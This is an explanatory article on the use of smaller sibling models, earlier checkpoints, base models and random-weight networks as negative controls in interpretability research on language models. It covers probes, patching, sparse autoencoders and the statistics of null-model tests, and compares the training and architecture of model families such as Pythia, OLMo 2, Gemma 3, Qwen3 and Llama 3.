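# Smaller and Earlier Sibling Models as Negative Controls in Interpretability

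## Negative controls and model families

A negative control is a case in which an experimenter expects to find nothing. It goes through the same procedure as the case of interest, so a positive result there exposes a fault in the procedure. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of neural networks. When they find a mechanism or representation in a large language model, they often repeat the analysis on a smaller or older model from the same developer, expecting to find nothing. Whether that model works as a negative control depends on why they expect to find nothing and on what else differs between the two models.

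Laboratory biology has the clearest examples of negative controls. A PCR test for a virus repeatedly copies a target stretch of genetic material, and a fluorescent tag lights up as the copies accumulate. Alongside the patients' samples, technicians run some wells that contain only water, as a negative control, and others that contain synthetic viral sequence, as a positive control. The positive control is known to contain the target, so a signal from it shows that the test could have detected the virus. Any signal from the water makes the whole set of results suspect, according to *Nucleic Acid and Immunological Diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2*.

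In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out its first COVID-19 test kits, and within days public health laboratories reported signals from wells with no virus in them. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, reran the test on a plate with 88 water wells. One component of the kit, N3, gave false positives in 97% of them, and another, N1, in 2%. N1 had been contaminated with a synthetic template in a research laboratory during quality checks. N3 had a design flaw that made two of its own ingredients stick to each other and produce a signal with no virus present. The false positives in water showed that something was wrong, but finding out what took sequencing. They could show this only because the water went through the same reagents, machine and heating cycles as a patient's sample.

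### Exposures and outcomes

Epidemiologists usually cannot standardise conditions in this way, so they adapted negative controls to observational data. In *Negative Controls: A Tool for Detecting Confounding and Bias in Observational Studies* (2010), Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen distinguished negative control exposures from negative control outcomes.

A negative control exposure replaces the suspected cause with something that could not produce the effect. Researchers who suspect that a mother's smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight can run the same analysis on the father's smoking. If the father's smoking is just as strongly associated with low birth weight, income or diet is a better explanation than anything that happens in the womb. A negative control outcome keeps the suspected cause and replaces the effect. If flu vaccination seems to protect older people from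 broken bones as well as from dying of flu, the people who got vaccinated were probably healthier to begin with.

Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate the 2010 definition as two conditions. The control must have no causal link to the other variable in the study (father's smoking must not itself affect birth weight). It must also share the "bias structure" of the variable it stands in for, so that the same confounders and errors act on both. Researchers cannot verify this second condition from the data, and a review they cite found that only 4.3% of 184 papers explained why they assumed it. Bots and colleagues also caution against reading too much into a null result, which can come from a small sample, from two biases that cancel, or from a control that shares too little with the variable it stands in for.

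In interpretability, the "exposure" is having the capability or mechanism in question, and the "outcome" is whatever the analysis reads out of the network. A model that lacks the capability therefore serves as a negative control exposure, because the analysis stays the same but the supposed cause of its result is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, they found regions that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The paper recommends the same kind of test for neural networks, using stand-ins such as random-weight networks and partly trained ones.

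A meaningless label serves as a negative control outcome. The researcher keeps the model the same and scrambles what the analysis is supposed to find. *Refit the Probe* (2026), following a method that John Hewitt and Percy Liang published in 2019, trained classifiers to read parity (whether a count is odd or even) from a network's activations. With the true labels, the classifiers were right at least 99.97% of the time. With labels shuffled across sequences, their average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, about what guessing would give. An unrelated task can also serve as a control. If the parts of a network that matter for completing a name matter just as much for adding two numbers, they are not specific to names.

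Shuffling the labels can show that a classifier is not fitting noise, but not whether it detects the concept or some word in the text that gives the answer away, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both. Researchers could separate these two possibilities with a model that processes the same text without having the concept, if they can find one.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The length of the vector is the model's width. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and a width of 768. Interpretability researchers have used it as a standard test case.

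The running vector at each token is the residual stream. A layer adds to it and does not overwrite it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what the layer's attention heads add, and m_ℓ is what its MLP adds. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another; GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so 144 in all. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. "Activations" is the general word for the numbers that appear in any of these places while the model processes a text. After the last layer the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

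*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 generated sentences of this type, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. For the store sentence, the property might be whether the repeated name is the one that came first. The researcher collects the activation vectors h at the last token of a few thousand such sentences, fits a weight vector w and an offset b, and checks on new sentences whether the sign of w·h + b gives the right answer. Researchers often report the result as AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example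 above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. A high score means that the activations contain the information, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on the store sentence but replaces one activation, such as the output of a single head, with its value from another input, in this case a sentence with three unrelated names. If "Mary" loses its lead over "John", the answer depended on something that head carried. Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the output and found that only a few heads, all in the final layers, had a large effect. Patching three of them cut the lead sharply, while patching two others widened it because those heads had been lowering the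 correct name's score.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. Setting the component's output to zero is crude and gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, so they preferred to replace the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the fact that there is a name but discards which name it is. When they ablated the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, other heads that normally don't copy the name did so instead. An ablation that changes little therefore doesn't prove that the component was inactive.

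A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components that suffices to reproduce a behaviour. The one for the store sentence has 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. Its faithfulness is how well those heads reproduce the full model's behaviour when the researcher corrupts everything outside them. (This circuit did well on the basic measures and failed the hardest tests that its discoverers devised.)

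Heads are large units, and single neurons are smaller but hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a sparse feature, which people label by looking at the text that activates it. One feature might respond to any name on its second appearance, such as the second "John". The dictionary depends on the autoencoder's training run as well as on the model. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

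All of these tools can return a low score for reasons unrelated to what the model contains, and a positive control is the way to detect this. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. The experiment measured how far a given direction in the activations lies within the span of directions for moral content. At the token just before the model's reply, directions already known to be moral scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. The activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with 40 or more at the tokens of the request, and this was too few for the measure to distinguish moral directions from random ones. If the experiment had tested only the direction of interest, a low score would have looked like evidence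 that moral content was absent.

### Families and siblings

A model family is a set of models that one developer builds in similar ways and usually releases under one name. GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 12 layers and a width of 768 to 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Newer families span a wider range, and people identify their members by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), such as 1 billion, 8 billion or 70 billion. The target model is the one in which researchers found the circuit, representation or behaviour, and the control model is the one on which they repeat the analysis for comparison. A sibling is a control model from the target's family.

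The obvious sibling to use is a smaller model from the same release, which ideally was trained on much the same text and lacks only the capacity for whatever the large model does. Another option is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the target saved partway through training. It has the same architecture and differs only in how much training it has had, but the developer has to have published it, as EleutherAI did with checkpoints of its Pythia models. An earlier release, such as last year's model under the same brand, is often easier to get, but it may share little with the target except the name, since developers change data and design between generations.

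The base model is the network after pretraining on next-token prediction but before post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning). It is a natural negative control for behaviour that post-training supposedly created, such as refusing harmful requests, but not for anything the model already learned in pretraining.

Checkpoints and base models also have the practical advantage of sharing the target's number of layers and width, so a researcher can compare the two models one attention head at a time or subtract one set of activations from the other. A smaller sibling's layers don't match the target's in this way. Layer 12 is the last layer of GPT-2 small but only a quarter of the way through the largest GPT-2. Some methods learn one dictionary of sparse features for two models of different shapes, but Barez and colleagues treat any feature that seems exclusive to one model as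 a hypothesis that needs further tests. Even when the control is the target's own base model, fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

Unlike a water blank in a lab assay, a smaller or earlier sibling model is not known to lack the concept being tested. Nobody removed the concept; the researcher infers its absence from the model's size or age. Much of the field instead expects models to share features and circuits. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses "universality" for the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models, and notes that findings from small models carry over to large ones only if they are universal. A researcher who studies a small model to learn about a large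 one therefore relies on the same overlap that would make the small model unsuitable as a negative control.

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to detect whether a character in a story holds a false belief, and the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95. The same procedure on the 1-billion-parameter sibling, with the same stories, gives 0.52. The researcher cannot conclude from this gap alone that the concept appears with scale, or that the probe on the large model detects more than the wording of the stories, even though the small model processed the same wording. The small model might represent the belief at a layer the researcher did not probe, or in a form that no linear classifier can read. It might also fail to follow the stories at all.

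## What a comparison with a sibling model can show

The false-belief probe scored 0.95 on the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.52 on its 1-billion-parameter sibling. A researcher could use that gap to argue that the probe detects the concept of false belief and not some giveaway in the wording. If the small model lacks the concept, a probe that detects it should fail there, while one that relies on wording should still succeed. The researcher could also argue that, if the probe works, the gap suggests the concept comes with scale or with more training.

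To test the probe on the small model, a researcher must already know that the model lacks the concept, and the probe can't establish that unless the researcher already trusts it. The 0.52 therefore can't serve both as a check on the probe and as evidence that the concept emerges with scale, unless there is independent evidence that the probe works or that the small model lacks the concept.

The two arguments also call for different reactions to a high score on the sibling. If the small model had scored 0.93, a researcher testing the probe would suspect that it responds to the wording. A researcher studying scale would conclude that small models have the concept too, and might be pleased, because small models would then be good places to study it. The score alone would not be enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

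Researchers have good reason to want the second kind of comparison. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, points out that most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint. Such work can describe what a model computes but not why it developed that computation. Comparing models can help explain this, but only if the method works on all of them.

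### Four conditions

A null result in a sibling model supports either argument only if four things are true:

1. Evidence that doesn't come from the method under test shows that the control model lacks the mechanism.
2. The method could have detected the mechanism in the control model, had it been there.
3. The researcher ran the same pipeline on both models.
4. No other difference between the models explains the result.

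If the small model can't answer questions about what the characters in the stories believe, that could be independent evidence that it lacks the relevant mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reserves the term "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis returns an explanation from a system that researchers know has no relevant mechanism. A positive result in a sibling whose abilities nobody has checked doesn't qualify, because the sibling may have the mechanism.

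In the OLMo-3 experiment, known moral directions scored below random ones, which raised the question of whether the method could have detected anything. The remedy is a positive control in the small model. It should test something about as subtle as a false belief that the small model demonstrably handles, such as which of two characters last held an object. An easier control, such as telling French stories from English ones in the 1-billion-parameter model, would show only that the code runs.

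To run the same pipeline on both models, the researcher has to repeat the search for the best settings, as well as keep the same stories, number of training examples and rule for choosing a layer. Suppose the researcher tried every layer of the large model with five prompt formats, kept the best combination, and ran only that combination on the small model. The large model would probably score higher even if neither model had the concept, because its score would be the best of hundreds of attempts, while the small model's would come from a single attempt.

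The last condition is the hardest to meet with a sibling, because models in one family can differ in much more than size, including training data and post-training. Such a difference matters for testing a probe if it could hide an artifact that would otherwise have shown up, and for attributing a finding to scale if it could have produced the finding.

In epidemiology, Bots and colleagues require a shared bias structure. Similarly, anything that could produce a misleading result on the target must also be able to produce one on the control. A probe too weak to detect a real concept in the small model is probably also too weak to detect a giveaway word there, so the second and third conditions protect against missing artifacts as well as mechanisms.

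### What each outcome permits

Either the control model has the mechanism or it doesn't, and either the method finds an effect there or it doesn't.

| Mechanism in the control model | Result of the method | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | The method passed a test, provided that it could have found something in this model. If no other difference explains the gap, the finding depends on whatever the target has more of. |
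| Absent | An effect | The method produces this effect without the mechanism. An effect of the same size in the target is no evidence for the mechanism there. |
| Present | An effect | The method works in this model, and the mechanism isn't special to the target. The comparison says nothing about artifacts. |
| Present | Nothing | The method misses the mechanism in this model, so its null results in similar models carry little weight. |

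The researcher observes the second column and has to establish the first by other means.

Misses like the one in the last row can be common, and researchers can measure how common by using data in which the right answer is known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations by mixing 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder to recover them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Failing to find a rare feature in a small model's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

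### What a null result is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to quantify how much these conditions matter. Of 200 hypothetical studies like the one on false belief, 100 have a real finding in the target model and 100 have an artifact, so the prior odds are even. In each study, the researcher repeats the analysis on a smaller sibling.

Suppose a finding is equally likely to be real or an artifact, and the analysis finds nothing in the sibling for 90% of real findings. In the other 10%, the sibling has the mechanism too, or the probe succeeds by chance. An artifact usually shows up in the sibling as well, so suppose the analysis finds nothing for only 10% of artifacts. Out of 100 real findings and 100 artifacts, 90 real findings and 10 artifacts would then give null results. A null result therefore raises the probability that the finding is real from 50% to 90%.

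Now suppose the method is weak in small models, so that it misses artifacts there too and finds nothing in the sibling for 60% of them. Real findings still give 90 null results, but artifacts give 60, so the probability that the finding is real rises only to 90 out of 150, or 60%. The researcher can't tell the two situations apart, because both produce a high score on the target and a score near chance on the sibling.

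In general, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by

P(nothing in the control | real finding) / P(nothing in the control | artifact)

which is 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. A positive control earns its keep by bringing down the bottom number. If the researcher shows that the probe can read an equally subtle property in the small model, a figure of 60% for missed artifacts is no longer plausible.

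A weak method does much less damage to a positive result. With the weak method, 10 of the real findings and 40 of the artifacts produce an effect in the sibling, so seeing one lowers the probability that the finding is real from 50% to 20%, compared with 10% for the strong method. Doubt about whether the sibling lacks the mechanism does more damage. If the sibling shares the mechanism in half of the real findings, then 50 real findings and 90 artifacts produce an effect there with the strong method, and seeing one lowers the probability only to 36%.

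A null result from a second small sibling is probably not independent of the first, because whatever makes the probe weak in a 1-billion-parameter model is likely to make it weak in a 3-billion-parameter model too. Two independent null results from the weak method would raise the probability to 69%, but the second adds no evidence if the same weakness causes both.

### Counting null models

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a given probe and model family. *The Dead Salmons* suggests a test that avoids guessing them by comparing the target with many null models, which lack the mechanism by construction. The researcher picks a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and measures it on the target. Then the researcher builds B null models, for instance by drawing new random weights B times, and repeats the whole analysis on each one,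 including training a new probe. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the target's) / (B + 1)

If the target were no different from the B null models, each of the B + 1 networks would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of ranking first. The smallest possible p is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 null models, and about 0.0099 with 100.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that without the added ones, a target that beats every null result gets a p-value of zero. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles for each, about 30 genes would get a zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. Searching through the parts of a language model also involves many tests. If a researcher compared each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads with its counterparts in 20 null models,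 about seven heads would reach the minimum p-value of 0.048 by chance.

With a single control model, B is 1 and p can't go below 0.5. The false-belief probe scored 0.95 on the target model and 0.52 on the control, which gives p = 0.5. A control score of 0.94 would give the same p, because the test uses only the ranking. The size of the gap is also hard to judge, since one null result can't show how much null results vary. The largest GPT-2 has three smaller siblings, and using all three as controls lowers the minimum p to 0.25.

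Even twenty siblings wouldn't solve the problem, because the formula is valid only if the networks are exchangeable. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) defines this to mean that, under the null hypothesis, reordering the observed and simulated results doesn't change their joint distribution. Models of different sizes aren't exchangeable. Suppose no model in a family has the concept, but the probe scores a little higher on wider models because it has more dimensions to work with. The largest model will then score highest almost every time. With twenty smaller siblings, the formula would give a p-value of 0.048 in nearly every study, when it should do so in one study out of 21.

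Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, show that dependence between the observation and the simulated copies can break the test. In one of their simulations, each copy taken alone has exactly the right null distribution, but a high observation tends to produce low copies. The observation then ranks first far too often, and the false positive rate greatly exceeds the nominal rate. They also prove that the false positive rate is at most twice the nominal rate if the observation and each copy are independent draws from the same distribution once some hidden variable is fixed. This guarantee would not cover a 1-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, because they would not be draws from the same distribution even if their shared training recipe were treated as the hidden variable.

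Random reinitialisations meet the requirement among themselves because they are independent draws from a distribution the researcher chose. The null hypothesis is that the trained target's value of the chosen statistic is drawn from the same distribution as theirs.

### Random networks as controls

An early use of random networks as controls comes from image classification. A saliency map is meant to mark the pixels that mattered for a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what the network learned, it should change when they destroy the learned weights. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and the GradCAM method changed, but maps from two popular variants,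 Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly did. The maps from these two variants looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Adebayo and colleagues also used a trained network as a control. They trained it on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new images it did no better than guessing. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a zero, as if the network had learned to recognise zeros.

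*The Dead Salmons* applies the idea to probes on language models and adds the Monte Carlo test. Its first two experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In the first, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive from negative sentiment, and did the same with 100 random reinitialisations of the network. The probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the probes on the random networks at any layer, though their advantage grew in the later layers. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can detect from the average that a sentence contained "awful" or "wonderful".

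For the second experiment, they trained probes on 500 sentences to label each word's part of speech. Probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks, but the margin was much smaller than it was over always guessing the most common label. Much of a word's part of speech can already be read from its token embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer, and this information is still readable after random layers. The comparison measures what the trained layers add to that information, so the other layers may still contain grammatical information even though they didn't significantly outperform the random networks.

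The third experiment revisits a well-known finding that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers averaged Pythia-160m's activations over the tokens of each place name and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude. This time they kept the trained embeddings in the 100 null models and randomised only the layers above them. They scored the results by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the regression predicts. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on that, and by the end of the network the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

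The trained layers therefore have a real effect, but it is small compared with what was already in the embeddings. A comparison with guessing would have made the whole 0.45 look like the result of the model's computation. Because the embeddings are also trained, the experiment doesn't show that the map was there without training, only that a model hardly needs its layers to produce most of it. The experiment also shows why a p-value should be reported with an effect size. With 100 null models, p can't fall below 0.0099, so it is the same whether the target is barely ahead of the best null model or 25 standard deviations ahead of the average.

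Sparse autoencoders have done worse in comparisons with random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model and three random versions. One was the model as it was before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance, but one of these versions kept the trained embeddings.

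Heap and colleagues judged the autoencoders mainly by a common automatic score. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "words about economic development". A language model then gets the description along with passages in which some tokens are highlighted, and picks out those where the highlighting matches the feature. The better it does, the more interpretable the feature supposedly is. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder, and in many settings the scores from trained and random models were hard to tell apart, including for Pythia-6.9b, where the curves overlapped.

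A metric that gave everything a high score would produce the same overlap, so the comparison also needed a case in which the metric should fail. This control replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise at every occurrence, so that no word had a consistent representation. The score fell to near chance. The metric therefore distinguishes structure from noise, but a random transformer given real text still has plenty of structure, because each word gets its own consistent activations.

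The features themselves were different. In the random models they tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", which made them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens, which is low when one token accounts for nearly all of it. Entropy stayed low in random models but rose from layer to layer in trained models, where some features responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found anything of interest in trained models, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

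The random networks were easier to distinguish from the trained one in Pythia-70m than in Pythia-6.9b, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of score clearly separated random from trained one-layer transformers. A researcher who validated the score on a small model, then relied on it for a large one, would have been misled. The kind of randomness also mattered. On several measures, the models with matched noise resembled the trained model more closely than its own untrained state did, probably because training changes the overall scale of the weights.

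Other methods do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in the raw dimensions of a transformer's activations, without training a classifier. The average score was 0.801 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for a random version of it, where 0.5 is chance. The scores were 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral 7B. Of the 175 features, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen or Gemma, and 11 did in the random Mistral. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similar words having similar embeddings. It used only one random initialisation for each model, so the Monte Carlo formula cannot give any single comparison a p-value below 0.5. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because the same pattern appeared in all three models.

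### Whether random weights are too easy

The usual complaint about controls with randomized weights is that nobody believes a trained model is random. If a finding disappears when every weight is randomized, it depends in some way on training, which most researchers would have accepted from the start. *The Dead Salmons* itself calls correcting for artifacts that also appear in randomized models a low bar.

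Yona and Greenfeld (2021) developed this criticism of the saliency experiments in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where they argued that the result depended on the images. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit, as a trained network's map should, so their agreement doesn't show that the mapping method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld made harder images by putting two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. On these, Guided BackProp passed the test it had previously failed. Its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for the random network highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients also passed. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to show which method is better.

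Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test can also favour the wrong methods. A method scores well if its maps change when the weights do, so one that outputs pure noise gets a top score because its map is different every time. Guided BackProp had done badly on the test, but it was better than plain gradients at identifying the regions where blurring affects the classifier's output. Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the upper layers of some networks leaves much of their behaviour in place, because skip connections carry the signal around the random layers, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. A transformer's residual stream is such a connection. Random layers add noise to it but don't erase the token's embedding, which is consistent with the modest drop from 0.45 to 0.38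 in the place-name experiment.

The noise example is the strongest reason to require evidence that the method could have detected the effect. A probe that detects nothing because it is broken will pass every negative control. Researchers can distinguish a working probe from a broken one only by checking that it detects the effect in the target model or in a positive control.

Random networks are still useful controls. The test may be easy to pass, but the sentiment probes on BERT failed it at every layer, and so did a standard score for sparse autoencoders on models of several sizes. Using 20 random networks also takes little compute, since usually only the probe or autoencoder needs training, and there is no dispute about whether the networks have learned the concept.

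Researchers can set a stricter baseline by leaving the model unchanged and randomising part of the interpretability tool. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the random part was the encoder, which determines when each feature activates. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts in the model.

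Here the network was fully trained, so the objection about random weights doesn't apply, and the scores still barely changed. One of the three versions is less random than it sounds, though, because its directions could change during training as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Learning could therefore account for up to 36% of a direction's squared length. This drift can't explain the scores of the two versions with fully frozen parts.

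Even a perfect set of null models couldn't show which of several explanations is right. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If B is set to zero, the output is still correct, so a circuit consisting of A alone is perfectly faithful. The same is true of B alone. Both circuits would beat a random network, and a control model that lacks both nodes couldn't help to choose between them. A further intervention on the target does help. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, and the circuit with only B fails to predict that.

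### What a trained sibling adds

A comparison with a random network can show that a probe is detecting vocabulary. If the phrase "while she was out" appears more often in the false-belief stories than in the others, that difference will also affect the random network's activations, and the probe will score above chance on them.

Suppose the giveaway is less superficial, and somebody moves an object in every false-belief story but not in the others. To represent that an object has moved, a network has to connect a verb with its object and with two locations, perhaps several sentences apart. A random network can't do this reliably, so the probe would score much lower on it, and the researcher would correctly conclude that the probe detects something the model learned. But the probe would be detecting that the ball is now in the box, not what Anna thinks about the ball. A 1-billion-parameter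 model that can follow the ball but can't answer questions about what Anna thinks would reveal this, because the probe would score well on it too.

A trained sibling can therefore test against alternatives that a random network can't represent, such as grammar, topic, the mood of a passage, or who did what to whom. Yona and Greenfeld's double photographs are a small example from vision. Besides the random network, they used one that had learned to recognise ordinary photographs but had no training on the new labels. It was to their target roughly what a base model is to its fine-tuned version. Unlike the random network, it could show that general visual training wasn't enough to make a map single out the espresso, because its maps highlighted both photographs.

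The same reasoning explains why *The Dead Salmons* includes partially trained checkpoints in its list of null models, next to random weights, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings tests whether the embeddings already contain the information. A random rotation leaves a linear probe's score essentially unchanged but destroys anything that depends on individual neurons, so it is useful for testing claims about neurons. An early checkpoint tests whether the finding depends on later training. If the false-belief probe already reached 0.90 on a checkpoint that failed every question about beliefs, it would be detecting something the model had learned before it could answer them.

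Unlike a model with random weights, a sibling model is not guaranteed to lack the property being studied. Checkpoints are also poorly suited to the Monte Carlo formula. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run have nearly the same weights, so a hundred of them are far from equivalent to a hundred independent draws.

Random networks can also help to interpret a sibling's null result. In the false-belief study, the researcher could randomise the weights of the 1-billion-parameter model and run the probe on that version too. If the random version scores 0.60 from vocabulary alone, the trained version's 0.52 is suspiciously low, because both versions received the same words. The researcher would then have to find out whether the probe works on the small model at all before concluding anything about false belief.

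## Differences within a family other than size

Comparing siblings isolates the effect of size only if little else differs between them. In most families in current use, siblings differ in many other ways, although researchers often describe them as the same architecture at different scales. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on seven times as many tokens as Gemma 3 1B and gave it a vision encoder, which the 1B lacks. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning a model with 8 billion parameters.

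The tables below compare families from five developers. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family built for research, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes another with fully public data. The other figures come from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and Meta's *Llama 3.2* announcement (2024) and *Llama-3.2-1B* model card. The Qwen3 widths are from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The Gemma widths are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of embedding parameters by the vocabulary size of 262,000 tokens. A dash marks a figure that developers give only in the model's configuration file.

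| Model | Training tokens | Layers | Width | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.3 trillion | 6 | 512 | multi-head |
| Pythia 160M | 0.3 trillion | 12 | 768 | multi-head |
| Pythia 410M | 0.3 trillion | 24 | 1,024 | multi-head |
| Pythia 1B | 0.3 trillion | 16 | 2,048 | multi-head |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | 24 | 2,048 | multi-head |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.3 trillion | 32 | 2,560 | multi-head |
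| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 32 | 4,096 | multi-head |
| Pythia 12B | 0.3 trillion | 36 | 5,120 | multi-head |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.05 trillion | 32 | 4,096 | multi-head |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.6 trillion | 40 | 5,120 | multi-head |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.6 trillion | 64 | 5,120 | grouped-query |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | – | about 1,150 | grouped-query |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | – | about 2,600 | grouped-query |
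| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | – | about 3,900 | grouped-query |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | – | about 5,400 | grouped-query |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 trillion | 28 | 1,024 | grouped-query |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36 trillion | 28 | 2,048 | grouped-query |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 trillion | 36 | 2,560 | grouped-query |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 36 | 4,096 | grouped-query |
| Qwen3 14B | 36 trillion | 40 | – | grouped-query |
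| Qwen3 32B | 36 trillion | 64 | – | grouped-query |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | up to 9 trillion | – | – | grouped-query |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 15 trillion | 32 | 4,096 | grouped-query |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 15 trillion | 80 | 8,192 | grouped-query |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 126 | 16,384 | grouped-query |

| Family | Same text across sizes? | Pruned or distilled in pretraining? | Post-training |
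|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Yes, in the same order | No | None |
| OLMo 2 | Same mix, in different amounts | No | Same recipe at every size |
| Gemma 3 | Different amounts; order not stated | Every size distilled | Distillation from a large teacher, then reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3 | Same amount; order not stated | No | 32B: four stages, with reinforcement learning. 14B and below: distillation from the 32B or a 235B model |
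| Llama 3.1 | Same corpus; order not stated | No | Same recipe, with the 405B's help for the smaller sizes |
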